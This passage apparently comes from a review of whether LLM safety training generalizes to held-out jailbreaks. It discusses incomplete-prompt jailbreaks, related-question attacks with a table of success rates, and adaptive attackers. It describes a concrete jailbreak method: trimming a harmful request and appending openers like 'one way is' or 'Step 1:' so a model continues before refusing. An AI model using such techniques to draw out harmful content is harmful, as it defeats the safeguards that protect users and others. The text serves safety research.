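Kirch and colleagues did not compute a distance between attacks, although their data suited it well. They omitted each of ten attacks in turn on five models, so they could have measured how far each omitted attack's activations lay from those of the other nine and checked whether that distance predicted the probe's accuracy. This would have required no new training or model outputs. The number of attacks in the training set could not have explained differences in accuracy, because every probe trained on nine.

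### Unfinished prompts

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) describe a case where training on some members of an attack family gave little protection against the others. Their jailbreaks remove the question mark from a harmful request and append the start of an answer, as in "[request], one way is". A model tends to finish the sentence before it refuses, by which point it may have given harmful details. Kim and colleagues sorted the added phrases into nine categories by function, including structural ("Step 1:"), illustrative ("for example") and instrumental ("by using").

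Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 unfinished requests, each paired with an immediate refusal. Each request ended with a bare comma, "for example" or "one way is". They then compared the attack success rate for each ending before and after training, along with the number of tokens the model wrote before refusing.

The results appear only in charts. Tuning made the model clearly more robust to "One way is" on both measures, but hardly changed its robustness to the other trained endings. Among the endings left out of training, the model became more robust to "Step 1:" and somewhat more vulnerable to most of the rest. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognize particular phrases. "One way is" is distinctive enough to serve as a warning sign, while "for example" occurs in so much harmless text that the model can't easily learn to refuse when it appears.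 The tuned model also improved more on ordinary finished requests, which were not in the training data, than on the unfinished requests that were.

The lack of improvement is a safer finding than the increases in vulnerability, which may not be real. The test used 210 questions, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and Kim and colleagues describe the changes for the omitted endings as marginal. The judge also counted any answer with a harmfulness score above zero as a success. On a sample of Llama's answers to prompts ending in "First,", the ASR was 63.3% according to the judge and 47.1% according to human raters.

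The vulnerability also depends on whether the prompt is wrapped in the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. When Kim and colleagues used the template, Llama gave harmful answers to 18.2% of unfinished prompts and 16.7% of finished ones. Without it, the figures were 57.9% and 32.9%, so a service that always applies the template would see much less of the problem on Llama. But on Qwen3 4B, the template raised both rates.

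An embedding measure would probably have been misleading here. Two prompts that make the same request and differ only in their last few words should have nearly the same embedding, so prompts with the omitted endings would all be very close to the training set. A developer who measured distance to the nearest training prompt would have expected protection to carry over to these endings, but for most of them it did not.

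Comparing endings by function predicts the results only a little better. Robustness improved against only one omitted ending, "Step 1:", which leads into a procedure much as "one way is" does. But "by using" and "First," also lead into a procedure, and training did not protect against them. Kim and colleagues computed neither kind of measure and trained on one selection of endings, so it is unknown whether six endings would have protected the model better than three.

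### Ordinary questions near a refused one

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps much closer to the training data. They started with 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which they call seeds, and used language models to write about 1,000 related questions for each. The instructions to these models never asked for a jailbreak, and most of the questions read like something an ordinary user might type. For comparison, they also generated about 1,000 paraphrases of each seed.

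The next table shows the results with the randomness setting at zero. The middle columns give the percentage of seeds for which at least one of the 1,000 prompts drew a harmful answer, and the last two give the average number of prompts that did.

| Model | Seed itself | At least one paraphrase | At least one related question | Successful paraphrases per seed | Successful related questions per seed |
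|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 89% | 22 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% | 91% | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 68% | 89% | 25 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 92% | 99% | 264 | 123 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 11% | 88% | 96% | 182 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 91% | 97% | 357 | 95 |

The high percentages come from allowing 1,000 tries. On the first three models, only 2% to 5% of the related questions worked. The score is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, about 63% of seeds would appear to have at least one successful prompt even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge in this study wrongly flagged 10.5% of the safe answers in a human-labelled test. It must do better on plain refusals, because the first three models almost never failed when they received the seed itself 100 times. Related questions are harder to judge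 because some of the successful ones, such as one asking how cybercriminals use infected computers for surveillance, could come from a student or a journalist.

Addepalli and colleagues did not remove any data from the models' training sets. They suggest that the first three models may have trained on the seeds, because they refused them so reliably, and that the other three had not trained on all of them. If so, the table fits the idea that distance from the training data matters. Related questions succeeded more often than paraphrases on the models that had probably trained on the seeds. On the other three, paraphrases succeeded two to four times as often as related questions, perhaps because they keep the harmful request intact.

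This is also the only one of the four studies with a distance measure. Addepalli and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each question and its seed and plotted ASR on GPT-3.5 against a minimum similarity. ASR fell as the minimum rose and was still close to 80% at 0.7. The fall could mean that distance from a refused request predicts failure, but a higher minimum also leaves fewer questions, and a score that needs only one success falls with fewer tries even if every question is equally dangerous. The seeds are also a poor stand-in for GPT-3.5's training data, because Addepalli and colleagues think it is one of the models that had not trained on all of them.

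They measured diversity as well, but for the attacks and not for a training set. Their score is the logarithm of the determinant of the similarity matrix K, which holds the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts:

$$\text{diversity} = \log \lvert \det K \rvert$$

For two prompts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair with similarity 0.5 scores log 0.75 = −0.29 and a pair with similarity 0.9 scores log 0.19 = −1.66. Higher scores mean more diversity, and two identical prompts score minus infinity. Related questions were more diverse than paraphrases by this measure, although the difference shrank when Addepalli and colleagues kept only the prompts that had succeeded. A diverse set of attacks may well find more weaknesses, but training on it may not repair them. Addepalli and colleagues suggest using the prompts as training data but did not test this.

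### Attackers who adapt

Testing on any fixed list of omitted families understates the risk from a real attacker, who can try prompts on the finished model and revise them until one works. Zhao and colleagues found that the preference-optimized version of STAIR gave harmful answers to 4.9% of prompts on average across eight fixed benchmarks, but to 40% of requests when attackers could adapt their prompts to its answers.
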